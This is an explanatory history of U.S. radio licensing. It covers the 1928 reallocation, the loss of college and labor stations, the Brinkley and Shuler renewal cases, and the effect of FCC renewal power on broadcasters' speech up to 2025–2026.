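More than half of the stations that closed had therefore not contested their closure, and some were barely operating. Frost (1937), in *Education's Own Stations*, a history of the licenses held by schools and colleges, describes a 25-watt station that a teacher ran in Atwood, Illinois, to broadcast high-school events. He left the school in June 1928, and the station lost its license on August 1. Larger commercial owners lost stations too, including the American Bond & Mortgage Company, which unsuccessfully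 challenged the closing of its Chicago-area station in court.

A station could keep its license and still lose much of the license's value. Beloit College's station in Wisconsin kept its license after a hearing, but in October the commission cut its power from 500 watts to 350 and ordered it to stop broadcasting at 4:30 p.m. The station's main program was a Sunday vesper service that began at 4:30. The college's president protested, but the commission refused to change the order.

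### General Order 40

On August 30 the commission issued General Order 40, which sorted the 90 American channels into classes. A later order set the power limit for the clear channels. Robinson voted against the plan, partly because he wanted that limit to be 10,000 watts.

| Class | Channels | Maximum power | Use at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | 25,000 watts, or 50,000 as an experiment | One station in the whole country |
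| High-power regional | 4 | 5,000 watts | Stations in two or more zones |
| Regional | 40 | 1,000 watts | Stations in two or three zones on most channels, and in all five on the rest |
| Local | 6 | 100 watts | Several stations in every zone |

The new assignments took effect at 3 a.m. on November 11, 1928, and most stations had to change frequency. Listeners stood to gain, because the commission expected the plan to make excellent reception possible on 80 percent of the channels. It admitted that whistles would spoil reception on the other channels except close to each station.

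The plan provided 40 full-time places for clear-channel stations, 125 for regional ones and 150 for local ones. After the summer's closures, about 620 stations remained for those 315 places. Many had to share hours with another station or go silent at sunset, so the hours a station was assigned became as important as its license.

*Radio Channels for College Stations* (1931), published in the educators' campaign bulletin *Education by Radio*, complained that the commission gave 40 of 79 channels to single stations and squeezed more than 550 other stations into the remaining 39. This slightly overstates the crowding, because it leaves out the 11 channels that American stations shared with Canada. Including those, the other stations had 50 channels, though they could use no more than 500 watts on the shared ones.

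### The networks' share

The clear channels were the most valuable assignments. According to *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* (McChesney 1991), by about 1931 NBC and its rival, the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), owned or had affiliation agreements with all but three of the 40 clear-channel stations. In 1927 the two networks had 44 affiliates between them, about 6 percent of all stations. Four years later they had 30 percent of stations, and nearly 70 percent of American broadcasting when McChesney takes hours on the air and transmitter power into account.

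The commission did try to limit network programs on the clear channels, but the networks were hard to restrain because so many listeners wanted their programs. When two neighboring clear-channel stations carry the same program, the second adds little for distant listeners. General Order 43, issued in September 1928, allowed clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other to carry the same program for only one hour an evening, with a few exceptions. The commission soon reported a "storm of protest" from listeners. The Department of Commerce's *Radio Service Bulletin* (1928) and its later issues show that the order was postponed five times and repealed in December 1929 without ever taking effect.

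### Counting the educational stations

Frost traced 202 broadcasting licenses that the government issued to educational institutions from 1921 to 1936, and found that they had lost 164 of them. The last column below follows from Frost's yearly counts:

| Year | New licenses | Licenses lost | Held at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 38 | 24 | 102 |
| 1925 | 25 | 37 | 90 |
| 1926 | 10 | 8 | 92 |
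| 1927 | 6 | 8 | 90 |
| 1928 | 4 | 23 | 71 |
| 1929 | 1 | 13 | 59 |
| 1930 | 0 | 9 | 50 |

By the end of 1936 only 38 were left. McChesney reports a similar decline, from about 100 college stations in 1927 to fewer than half as many by 1930, but he cites Frost, so this is not independent confirmation.

The sources disagree about how many college stations there were at the earlier peak. McChesney's article says they numbered "in the hundreds" in the mid-1920s, but Frost's year-end figures never much exceed 100, even though they include high schools and trade schools. *The Rise & Fall of Broadcast Reform*, which summarizes McChesney's research, gives 128 for 1925. That may count every station licensed at any time during the year. Frost's tables imply 127 such stations, of which 90 remained in December.

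Church and labor stations are harder to count. McChesney estimates that there were about 200 nonprofit stations of all kinds in 1927 and less than a third as many by 1933. In 1934 they accounted for 2 percent of American broadcasting time. The Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order, kept their New York station, WLWL, but repeatedly had to defend it before the commission. The North Shore Church in Chicago lost its station, WPCC, to the station in Gary, Indiana.

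### How the University of Arkansas lost its station

Most educational stations that closed did so for reasons other than the commission refusing them a license. The University of Arkansas, for example, gave up KUOA after more than three years of losing broadcast hours and paying for hearings. Frost reconstructed this history from university letters and government files.

In 1925 the station had 750 watts, unlimited hours and a good frequency, 1,000 kHz. On October 30, 1928, the commission moved it to 1,390 kHz, near the top of the band, where it had to share time with KLRA, a commercial station in Little Rock. The two divided the hours equally, then traded some under a contract that either could end with 30 days' notice. When the university gave notice, KLRA refused to return the hours. The commission declined to intervene, so the university sued in federal court and won.

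KLRA then asked the commission for all the time on the channel. The university sent representatives to Washington, at considerable expense, and won again. When KLRA applied a second time, the university paid for another defense, but the commission gave KLRA three quarters of the time, including every night hour. The commission also told the stations to sign an agreement fixing their schedules. KLRA refused, and it had little reason to sign, because until both stations did, KUOA could broadcast only by day, with just six hours a week suitable for lectures.

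The university leased the station to a hotel company in May 1932 and sold it the next year. The commercial owners then obtained full daytime hours on a frequency as good as the one the university had used in 1925. The university's president, J. C. Futrall, concluded that the commission gave "all the advantage to the commercial stations." But he also said the university had never had enough money to reach the whole state, and that its professors lost interest in preparing programs. He doubted that the university would accept a good station even as a gift.

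### The labor station

The Chicago Federation of Labor, which had found no free channel in January 1926, obtained a license for WCFL later that year. Godfried (1997), in *WCFL, Chicago's Voice of Labor*, reports that the commission treated the station well at first. In May 1927 the commission let WCFL keep its 1,500 watts and most of the hours on a frequency it shared with a Chicago high school. In one week of June 1928, labor programs took up 6.5 of the station's 64 hours and entertainment nearly three quarters, slightly less than on prominent commercial stations.

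WCFL's manager, Edward Nockels, wanted the station to reach the whole country. In January 1928 he applied for 10,000 watts, with an option for 50,000, and in May the federation bought 100 acres outside Chicago for a new transmitter. That November the commission put WCFL on 970 kHz, a western clear channel, with 1,500 watts, and required it to stop broadcasting at sunset on the Pacific Coast. In winter that was early evening in Chicago, about when working people were getting home.

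The Chicago Federation of Labor had asked for 770 kHz, 25,000 watts and unlimited hours. WBBM in Chicago had four sevenths of the time on that channel, and KFAB in Lincoln, Nebraska, had the rest. The Federal Radio Commission refused the request, and the appeals court upheld the refusal. Martin (1930), in *Chicago Federation of Labor v. Federal Radio Commission*, held that stations with good records should keep their places unless there were "clear and sound reasons of public policy" for removing them. WBBM had $150,000 invested in it and spent about $300,000 a year. KFAB was Nebraska's only high-power station on a clear channel. Neither station was likely to find another channel, because the Midwest already had more than its share.

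The federation argued that labor organizations were large and important enough to deserve a good channel of their own. It conceded that WCFL had not been as useful as it wished, but blamed the station's limited hours. That excuse was weak for the period before November 1928, when WCFL had been on the air most evenings. It was stronger for the period afterwards, and Martin did not explain how a station could build a strong record without evening hours.

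The court also approved the commission's rule that an applicant must name one frequency. Martin thought this was only fair to the stations already using that frequency, which needed notice and a chance to respond. But the rule turned the federation's request for a better assignment into a challenge to two particular stations. It was reasonable to protect Nebraska's only station of its kind. Because the federation had asked for the whole channel, though, protecting that station did not settle whether the federation should have some of WBBM's hours.

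Martin had also considered General Electric's investment when he restored WGY's evening hours a year earlier. Giving owners credit for money they had already spent fits poorly with the commission's August 1928 statement that holding a license gave no protection.

### Was it favoritism?

McChesney argues that the commission chose to strengthen commercial broadcasting. By McChesney's account, the three commissioners who worked out the reallocation all had close ties to the industry and met privately with broadcasters and with engineers who often worked for broadcasters, while Congress and the public had almost no say. The last claim is partly unfair, since the commission held a large public hearing in April 1928. But that hearing was about general plans, and the commissioners worked out the station assignments in July and August.

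The commission could also favor commercial owners without doing so openly. Godfried writes that it favored stations with experience, superior equipment and money. Its hearings then made staying on the air more expensive. McChesney describes a "vicious cycle" in which the commission cut nonprofit stations' hours and power because they were poor, which made it harder for them to raise money. The University of Arkansas went through much of this.

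The commission replied that it had never favored a station because of its network connections. It said it judged stations by their history, popularity, equipment and obedience to the rules, and that many joined a network only after they got good assignments. In June 1928, for example, it raised the power of WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin, so that President Coolidge would have good reception at his summer home. Soon afterward, the station joined a network on its own initiative.

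McChesney's figure for the clear channels is weak evidence of bias. Networks wanted affiliates that many people could hear, so they would have sought out clear-channel stations however the commission had chosen them. A list of the stations' affiliations in September 1928, when the commission announced its choices, would be much better evidence of bias than a count from about 1931.

The network stations' better equipment is a more limited defense of the reassignments. In TIME's *Today's Media Landscape Took Root a Century Ago*, the historian Bruce Schulman accepts that these stations had the best equipment but criticizes the government for not seeking a wider range of broadcasters. A powerful transmitter on a stable frequency served more listeners, but the commission could have offered a nonprofit group a good channel on condition that it buy such a transmitter. The Chicago Federation of Labor,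 for example, already had land for one.

A few state colleges did get a share of a clear channel, and their experience supports the argument that money was the larger problem. In Alabama, three state colleges ran WAPI, a 5,000-watt station in Birmingham. The city paid up to $20,000 a year toward its costs until late 1931, when the city's own finances failed. The colleges could not cover the costs alone, and they leased the station to a private company in August 1932. They kept seven free hours a week but could not afford the telephone lines to bring their programs to the studio.

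New Mexico's agricultural college had permission to use 20,000 watts on a clear channel it shared with a station in Oregon. It could not pay to run the station, and in 1931 agreed to lease it to a newspaper publisher for $50,000 over ten years. A legislative committee later found that the college had received no rent. Antioch College in Ohio had stopped broadcasting in 1927, before the reallocation, partly because it could not afford the new equipment the commission required.

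Educational stations were also failing long before General Order 40. Frost's survey lists 164 licenses that institutions lost, 102 of them before 1928. The worst year was 1925, before the commission existed. Half of the lost licenses had lasted less than two years.

The number of stations run by institutions stayed near 90 from the end of 1925 to the end of 1927, because new stations replaced most of the ones that closed. It then fell to 50 in three years, as institutions lost 45 licenses and gained only five. The commission did not cause all of this decline, since new licenses had been getting rarer since 1925. Still, losses jumped from eight a year to 23 in 1928. Poverty explains why so many of these stations were weak, but not why their number fell so sharply just as the commission began its hearings and reassignments.

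The evidence that the commission preferred well-financed incumbents is therefore stronger than the evidence that it planned to help the networks. The commission also never measured, in any hearing, the harm this preference did to nonprofit broadcasting as a whole. It compared stations one at a time, and a commercial station with a large audience could easily look better than a college station in every comparison. It had no rule for how many nonprofit stations the country should have.

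### The Wagner-Hatfield amendment

In October 1930, sixty delegates from college stations and educational groups met in Chicago. *Struggle for Survival*, a news report of the meeting, says they voted to ask Congress to reserve at least 15 percent of channels for education. Senator Simeon Fess of Ohio introduced a bill to reserve 15 percent, which was before Congress from 1931 to 1933 but did not pass. The campaign's allies included labor unions, the Paulist Fathers, the American Civil Liberties Union, and newspapers that saw commercial radio as a business threat.

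In 1934, while Congress was writing the Communications Act, Senators Robert Wagner of New York and Henry Hatfield of West Virginia proposed reserving 25 percent of broadcasting facilities for nonprofit stations, or 22 to 23 of the 90 channels. Nonprofit stations then supplied only 2 percent of broadcasting time, so commercial stations would have had to give up much of that space. Henry Bellows, a member of the original radio commission who had become a lobbyist for the National Association of Broadcasters, said such a measure would have "destroyed the whole structure of broadcasting in America."

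That was an exaggeration, since commercial stations would have kept three quarters of the facilities. Money was a more serious difficulty, because a reserved channel would have protected the University of Arkansas from KLRA, but WAPI would still have needed money for its telephone lines.

The Senate defeated the amendment in May 1934 by 42 votes to 23. By then, senators had seen more than five years of the commission's assignments, so the vote gives some support to Hazlett's view that Congress accepted a bargain with established broadcasters. The final Act required the new FCC to study whether to reserve fixed percentages and report by February 1935.

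The FCC advised against it in January 1935 and proposed a conference on cooperation between educators and commercial broadcasters. The conference led to a committee of forty people from both sides. By August 1937, according to the preface to Frost's book, the committee's members had generally agreed that no proposal so far would solve the problem and that they needed more research.

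## Why did John Brinkley and Robert Shuler lose their licenses?

Many stations that suffered in the reassignments lost out to rivals with better equipment or more money. John Brinkley, a Kansas surgeon, and Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles minister, lost their stations mainly because of what they broadcast. The commission refused to renew Brinkley's license in 1930 and Shuler's in 1931. An appeals court upheld both decisions, although the Radio Act prohibited censorship.

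### A ban on censorship and a duty to judge

Section 29 of the Act denied the commission "the power of censorship" over broadcasts. It also prohibited any regulation or condition that would "interfere with the right of free speech by means of radio communication." The only content the section itself banned was obscene, indecent or profane language.

But the commission also had to apply the public-interest test at every renewal, and it could hardly judge a station's service without considering its programs. An owner could therefore lose a license over programs the station had already broadcast.

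Congress had given the commission little help with this conflict. Carol's (1958) study of the debates, *An Analytical Review of Congressional and Judicial Comments Concerning the Federal Regulation*, found that in 1926 and 1927 members said comparatively little about controlling programs. Senator Howell did warn his colleagues against "reasoning by analogy" from newspapers. He said the country had tens of thousands of newspapers and magazines but would only ever have a limited number of radio stations.

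### Medicine by number

Brinkley became known for implanting goat glands in men who hoped to recover their sexual vigor. According to Kahn, he had bought his medical degrees from diploma mills, though he had a reputation as a skilled surgeon. He owned a hospital in Milford, Kansas, and controlled KFKB, a 5,000-watt station among the most popular in the country.

For three half-hours a day, Brinkley answered letters from listeners on a program called the "medical question box." He read out their symptoms, diagnosed them without an examination, and usually recommended his own medicines, which the public knew only by number. Listeners bought these from druggists in his Brinkley Pharmaceutical Association, who paid a fee on many of the sales, and the fees went to the station. On April 1, 1930, he prescribed for 44 people and told 34 of them to take his own preparations. He told one of them, a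 woman who had lost an ovary and apparently wanted a child, to take Women's Tonic No. 50 and numbers 67 and 61 for three months. He first suggested that another listener had gallstones, then changed this to kidney stones and prescribed three numbered remedies.

KFKB took in $37,901 from February to April 1930. The druggists' association supplied $27,856 of this and the hospital $6,500, so about nine tenths of the station's income came from Brinkley's own businesses.

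*"Fighting Bob" Shuler and KGEF* (Orbison, 1975) recounts that newspapers exposed Brinkley's methods and the American Medical Association put pressure on the commission. After a three-day hearing in May 1930, the commissioners voted three to two against renewing the license. They found that prescribing for unseen patients based on their letters endangered public health, and that Brinkley ran the station only in his own interest.

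The appeals court let KFKB stay on the air while it considered the case, then upheld the commission in *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission* on February 2, 1931. Justice Charles Robb wrote that the commission had not censored the station, because it had not examined any program before broadcast and had only used "its undoubted right to take note of appellant's past conduct." Because there were few channels, the commission had to consider the quality of a station's service, and Robb thought a station's past conduct was good evidence of how it would serve the public in the future.

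This answered only half of the objection. Censorship traditionally means that an official must approve material before publication, and Brinkley had not needed anyone's approval. But Section 29 separately protected free speech by radio, and Robb did not discuss that protection. Kahn invites readers to base a dissent on this omission.

The commission's health finding was still a strong reason to act. Brinkley's way of practicing medicine on the air would have been just as dangerous by mail, and the commissioners could object to it without judging anyone's opinions. Kansas later revoked his medical license too, but he kept broadcasting to Americans from Mexico for another decade.

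The finding about private interest was also well supported, but the limits of such a principle are less clear, because department stores and radio manufacturers had also opened stations to help sell their own goods. KFKB was an extreme case because nearly all its income came from its owner's businesses, and much of that income depended on the medical program. Robb went further than he needed to when he added that the broadcast band had no room for "every business or school of thought." The commission had not accused Brinkley of belonging to a school of thought, and belonging to one would not have endangered public health.

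### The minister and the city

Shuler was the minister of Trinity Methodist Church, South, in Los Angeles. A wealthy widow gave him $25,000 toward the equipment for his station, KGEF, and he first received a license in December 1926. KGEF broadcast about 23 hours a week. Shuler used three of those hours for talks in which he accused the city's politicians, police, prosecutors and judges of corruption, often by name.

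Orbison judges that many of these accusations were correct. Others were false, and Shuler often relied on secret informants and innuendo. He was also openly hostile to the Catholic Church. When Al Smith, a Catholic who opposed Prohibition, ran for president in 1928, Shuler said he was fighting Smith "ten times as hard" over his religion as over his views on alcohol.

Shuler was twice convicted of contempt of court. During a manslaughter trial in 1929, he predicted a hung jury and claimed to know which juror would cause it. That conviction rested on the timing of his remarks, so the judge did not have to decide whether they were true. The next year he attacked judges handling the Julian Petroleum fraud, in which about 40,000 stockholders had lost money, and he spent 15 days in jail.

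When KGEF applied for renewal in September 1930, several people in Los Angeles objected. The main complainant was George Lyon, a restaurant-supply businessman whom Shuler had never mentioned on the air. In January 1931 the commission held a hearing in Los Angeles, its first outside Washington, and let Lyon's lawyers present the case against the station. They called 55 witnesses. One of the lawyers, Lloyd Nix, was a former city prosecutor whom Shuler had criticized and who had lost his post a few months earlier.

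Ellis Yost, the commission's chief examiner, recommended renewal. He agreed that Shuler had injured people's reputations with unchecked statements. But Yost thought he had to consider all of KGEF's programs, and that Shuler's talks could justify closing the station only if they did more harm than the rest did good. He also concluded that Section 29 gave the commission no power to keep Shuler off the air while allowing the station's other programs to continue.

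Lyon's lawyers filed objections to Yost's report. *Yost Report Attacked in KGEF Case* (1931), an item in the trade newsletter Heinl Report, attributed the objections to "civic interests of Los Angeles." The lawyers argued that, by Yost's reasoning, Benedict Arnold would be a national hero because he had served well for years and betrayed his country only once, and a station could exceed its permitted power for three hours a week if it complied the rest of the time. This was a good criticism of Yost's arithmetic, but the comparison with power was weak because the commission had rules about power that a station owner could look up, while the Act contained no rule against sensational talks.

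Shuler damaged his own case when he argued it in Washington in September 1931. He referred to a Catholic member of the commission, although it had none, and Commissioner Robinson challenged him to name the man.

On November 13 the commission rejected Yost's recommendation and ordered KGEF off the air immediately. It gave ten grounds, most of which concerned Shuler's talks. The commissioners found them sensational rather than instructive, and likely to provoke religious strife. They also objected that he attacked officials and courts without establishing the facts, and cited his contempt convictions. Other grounds had little to do with speech: Los Angeles already had 18 other stations, the frequency could be used elsewhere, and Shuler owned a station licensed to his church.

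Orbison concludes that political pressure may have cost Shuler his license. There is good evidence that influential people wanted him silenced. Days after the hearing, Lyon wrote to his other lawyer that he was asking the Bar Association, the Chamber of Commerce, the stock exchange and the Board of Supervisors, among others, to help pay the lawyer's fee. In 1974 Lyon told Orbison that Shuler's opponents had sent the commission newspaper reports of an "anti-Shuler" meeting attended by 60,000 people. They did not mention that nearly all of the crowd had come to support Shuler.

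The evidence that this pressure decided the commissioners' votes is much weaker. Shuler claimed that businessmen had used their influence with senators and commissioners, and that the commission made up its mind before reading the testimony. But he had a stake in the case, and the commission could have reached the same decision without that influence because it disliked his broadcasts. Whether it had any right to act on that dislike would still be in question.

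### *Trinity Methodist Church v. Federal Radio Commission*

The appeals court had let KFKB stay on the air during its appeal, but it would not let KGEF do so. Shuler's lawyer was Louis Caldwell, the commission's former general counsel. According to Broadcasting's *Counsel Asks Writ Of Supreme Court In Shuler Appeal* (1931), Caldwell asked the Supreme Court in December to take up the case before the appeals court had ruled. The Court refused. The magazine Radio Doings wrote that the case would make history only if the appeals court ruled on free speech rather than on the facts.

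Caldwell argued that the commission was restricting Shuler's future speech because of what he had already said. He also called the hearing unfair because Shuler had received no list of charges, had to defend broadcasts up to three years old, and had no chance to respond to the point about using his frequency elsewhere. The commission's lawyers replied that Section 29 did not apply to renewals. They said that a license was a privilege and that the First Amendment did not limit Congress's power over radio.

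On November 28, 1932, the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia upheld the commission in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission*. Justice D. Lawrence Groner accepted that the First Amendment generally prevents the government from stopping speech in advance but lets it punish abuses afterwards. However, he regarded the refusal of a license as a regulation of interstate commerce. Congress could keep stolen cars and adulterated food out of that commerce, and in his view it could also withhold a license from someone who had used one to broadcast "defamatory and untrue matter." Shuler remained free to criticize officials and the Catholic Church, subject to the law of slander, but he could not demand a radio channel to do so.

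Groner also rejected the claim that the commission had taken Shuler's property. He compared Shuler to a lumber company that had built a wharf in Norfolk harbor with Virginia's permission. When the federal government moved the harbor line and wanted the wharf removed, it owed the company nothing. This part of the opinion is convincing because every station owner had signed the waiver of rights that the Act required.

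The argument about speech is less convincing. The commission objected to KGEF largely because of Shuler's message, whereas Congress does not ban the transport of stolen cars because of any message they carry. Groner worried that broadcasters would "offend the religious susceptibilities of thousands" and cause "civic discord." But almost any serious accusation against a city government, true or false, causes some discord.

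Some of Groner's facts were doubtful too. He wrote that Shuler had threatened on the air to disclose damaging information about a prominent man unless he received $100. Shuler testified that he had been joking with a member of his congregation during an appeal for a church building fund, and the member confirmed this. Groner also wrote that Shuler had "alluded slightingly to the Jews as a race." Orbison found three broadcasts in the hearing exhibits that mentioned Jews. Two used the word only to identify people, and in the third Shuler suggested that a man had changed a Jewish name to a French one. The evidence that Shuler was hostile to Catholics was much stronger.

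In January 1933, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling. The Court can refuse a case without agreeing with the lower court's decision, so Orbison reads too much into the refusal by calling it tacit support for the commission's review of past programs.

### The Minneapolis newspaper

The Supreme Court had already considered a similar problem in *Near v. Minnesota*, decided in June 1931. Jay Near published a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters and was viciously antisemitic. A Minnesota law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances. After reviewing nine issues, a judge barred Near from publishing anything else of that kind.

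The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the order was an unconstitutional prior restraint. People the paper had defamed could sue it, but the state could not suppress future issues because of past ones. The Minnesota law let a publisher defend himself by proving that his charges were true and that he had published them for good reasons. The majority thought that having to prove this to a judge was itself censorship.

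*Near* is hard to reconcile with Robb's reasoning in the Brinkley case four months earlier. The judge in Minneapolis had not read Near's articles before they appeared either. He had taken note of past conduct and used it to prevent more of the same. Shuler also had to satisfy officials before he could continue, because applicants for renewal had to show that they would serve the public. Groner cited *Near* for the principle that people may publish first and answer for it later, but did not explain why the commission's order was different.

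Shuler was less restricted than Near, who risked punishment for contempt if he published a similar paper anywhere in the state. Shuler lost one outlet but kept his pulpit and his magazine. He also bought time on another Los Angeles station in 1932, when he ran for the U.S. Senate and won about 500,000 votes. But he could speak on someone else's station only if the owner, who also needed a license, agreed. In 1943 a Pasadena station dropped his program after the FCC asked it for copies of his broadcasts.

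The better argument for treating radio differently is the shortage of channels, which had no equivalent in printing. Caldwell was therefore wrong to dismiss the difference between a newspaper and a station as unimportant. The shortage explains why the government had to turn some people away, but it does not justify letting officials choose whom to reject by judging whether applicants' criticism of other officials was fair. None of the commission's ten grounds was that a particular applicant would have used the channel better than Shuler.

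Courts could have tested Shuler's accusations one at a time in slander suits and left KGEF on the air. Only one of his targets, Police Chief James Davis, had sued him, and Davis dropped the case before trial. Groner thought such suits were inadequate because only the person attacked could bring one. This is a fair concern about a man who had a large audience and habitually didn't check his facts, but it applied to Near's newspaper as well.

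The decision against Brinkley may be easier to reconcile with the reasoning in *Near* than the one against Shuler. A government can prohibit doctors from treating patients they have never examined without deciding which opinions people may hear. But the commission closed all of KFKB, although Robb himself described much of its programming as "entertaining and unobjectionable." If Yost was right about Section 29, its ban on censorship would have prevented the commission from ordering Brinkley to drop only the question box, while allowing the more severe step of closing the station.

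### How often it happened

The commission often refused renewals, but rarely because of programs alone. For example, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (1931) upheld a refusal to renew the license of an owner who was hopelessly insolvent. Even in disputes about content, the commission often had another objection. There were many complaints about KVEP, an Oregon station on which Robert Duncan attacked chain stores and the congressman who had beaten him in an election. But the trade publication Radio World reports that Duncan also used profanity, which Section 29 banned, and would not sign off when another station was due to use the frequency.

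The commission did not close every station with unpopular politics. About two weeks before it shut down KGEF, it renewed the license of WEVD in New York, which belonged to a fund named after the Socialist leader Eugene Debs. Broadcasters' News Bulletin's *Commission Deletes Four Stations* (1931) reports that the commissioners overruled their examiner to renew WEVD's license, and that two of them dissented. They refused four other renewals the same week.

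Kahn describes the FCC, which inherited this power in 1934, as "timid" about using it. In the few cases where the FCC refused to renew a license because of a station's programs, it usually had another reason too, such as false statements by the owner. Courts that upheld these refusals tended to rely on the other reason. The FCC more often tried to influence programs through speeches and policy statements.

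## How has the power to renew licenses affected what broadcasters say since 1934?

The FCC has renewed nearly every broadcast license since 1934. The renewal power can still change what a station airs, because defending a program costs money even when the station wins. Suppose a controversial talk show earns its station $20,000 a year, and answering a complaint about it would cost $100,000 in legal fees. If the chance of a complaint in any year is above one in five, the owner saves money by dropping the show, even though no official has asked the station to drop it.

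WABC-TV, ABC's New York station, quoted a 1975 statement by David Bazelon, chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, in its *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal*, filed in May 2026. Bazelon called losing a license the main threat, but thought "sub rosa bureaucratic hassling" was more pervasive. He meant inquiries, record-keeping and lawyers' bills.

The FCC can also leave a renewal pending. The station stays on the air, but buyers and lenders may hesitate. The FCC must approve the transfer of licenses when a broadcaster wants to merge, and a company that loses money with every month of delay has a strong reason to offer concessions. Public warnings take the commission even less effort, since one statement reaches every station.

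### From a ban on editorials to the fairness doctrine

The FCC made one of its most influential early statements about programs when it renewed a station's license. In 1937 and 1938 the Boston station WAAB broadcast editorials supporting political candidates. The Mayflower Broadcasting Corporation applied for WAAB's frequency. In January 1941 the FCC rejected Mayflower's application and renewed WAAB's license, noting that the station had stopped its editorials and promised not to resume them. It added that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate." Other owners learned that editorials could put their licenses at risk.

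In 1949 the FCC reversed itself and allowed station owners to broadcast editorials. Under what became known as the fairness doctrine, every station had to give a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance and give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to reach its audience. This was looser than the equal-opportunity rule for candidates, because the station chose the issues and the speakers and could present the other side in a different program.

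The duty to present both sides of a dispute discouraged stations from meeting their other duty, which was to cover it. A station that covered a dispute risked a complaint that it had been one-sided, and from 1963 it had to give the other side free time if nobody would pay. Ignoring the dispute was usually safer, because the FCC hardly ever enforced the duty to cover it. In a rare exception in 1976, it faulted a West Virginia station for neglecting the issue of strip mining.

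### *Red Lion*

In November 1964 WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a 15-minute program in which the evangelist Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook. Cook had written a book critical of Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to provide the time. In 1967 the commission turned this practice into a written rule. A station that broadcast an attack on someone's character during a discussion of a public issue had to notify that person within a week, supply a tape, transcript or summary, and offer time for a reply.

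The Supreme Court unanimously upheld both the order and the rule in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Justice Byron White relied on the scarcity rationale, which the Court had first adopted in 1943. He reasoned that if 100 people want licenses and there are only 10 frequencies, the government must turn 90 away, so nobody can have a constitutional right to a license comparable to the right to publish. The government could therefore require licensees to carry other views on their channels. White put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters.

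In *Red Lion* (1969), broadcasters warned that the FCC's fairness rules would make them avoid controversy. Justice White called this "at best speculative." He said that the FCC could insist on coverage of public issues, and that the Court could reconsider if the rules reduced that coverage. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers, partly because editors might avoid controversy to escape the cost of printing replies. The Court did not mention *Red Lion*, where it had found the same prediction about broadcasters speculative.

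### Complaints as a political weapon

Cook's complaint was less spontaneous than the Court's account suggested. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that the Democratic National Committee had supported Cook's work on right-wing radio. Its allies monitored hostile programs during the 1964 campaign, demanded time to reply, and won more than 1,600 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, a Commerce Department official under President Kennedy, told Friendly that the strategy was to make these programs too expensive for stations to continue.

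This evidence is unusually good because participants described what they were trying to do. It shows their intent better than the campaign's effect, since nobody counted how many stations dropped programs because of it, and some may have dropped them for lack of listeners.

On a September 1972 White House tape, President Nixon, a Republican, predicted that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licenses. A few months later, several groups, some of whose members had ties to Nixon, challenged the licenses of the company's two Florida stations. Nobody has proved that the White House organized the challenges. The company kept both licenses, and the Post kept reporting on the Watergate scandal. But its publisher, Katharine Graham, later put the legal costs at more than $1 million, which a small station would have found much harder to pay.

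Station owners also had one actual loss of a license to worry about. In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the license of WXUR, a fundamentalist preacher's station near Philadelphia, partly because it had violated the fairness doctrine. The FCC also found that WXUR's owners had misled it about their programming plans.

### Repeal and the rise of talk radio

By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged the discussion it was supposed to promote. Congress voted to write the doctrine into law in 1987, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine that August. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's 2026 filing, *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements*, quotes the commission's conclusion that the scarcity rationale "no longer justifies a different standard of First Amendment review" for broadcasters.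 The rule on personal attacks survived until 2000.

If the fairness doctrine had kept radio stations away from controversial issues, coverage of those issues should have grown after its repeal in 1987. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested this in a 1997 article, using yearly counts of station formats from 1975 to 1995. The share of AM stations with a news, talk or public-affairs format rose from about 7 percent in 1987 to about 28 percent in 1995, well above the earlier trend. The share of FM stations with these formats rose by only a few percentage points.

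The timing fits Hazlett and Sosa's view that the doctrine had suppressed such programs. The difference between AM and FM needs another explanation, though, because the FCC repealed the doctrine for both at once. Music listeners had been moving to FM for its better sound, which left AM owners looking for something else to broadcast. Satellites had also made national talk shows cheap to distribute, and Rush Limbaugh's began in 1988. Repeal probably made it safer for AM stations to replace music with one-sided political talk, but the format counts cannot separate its effect from these other changes.

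The counts are also weak evidence of what individual stations censored before 1987. A music station that dropped an editorial out of caution would still have counted as a music station, and a talk station could have broadcast gardening advice or politics. Station records of programs that owners planned and then cancelled would be better evidence of self-censorship. The FCC collected broadcasters' accounts of self-censorship before the repeal, but those broadcasters wanted the doctrine repealed.

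### Mergers and warnings since 2025

For most of the next four decades the FCC avoided judging programs. In 2017 President Trump called for action against networks he disliked, but the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, resisted, saying that he believed in the First Amendment. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, wrote in 2021 that a newsroom's choice of stories "should be beyond the reach of any government official." The Technology Policy Institute's *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC's Bluff*, by the former FCC lawyer Jon Nuechterlein, compares these statements with Carr's conduct since he became chairman in January 2025.

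Mergers gave him the most direct influence. In July 2025 the film company Skydance was waiting for approval to buy Paramount, the owner of CBS. Skydance promised the FCC that it would have no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs and would appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC approved the deal two days later. WABC-TV cites Skydance's promise on DEI as one of several such commitments that the commission "extracted" from companies with pending deals. Because these promises are formally voluntary, nobody has much reason to challenge them in court.

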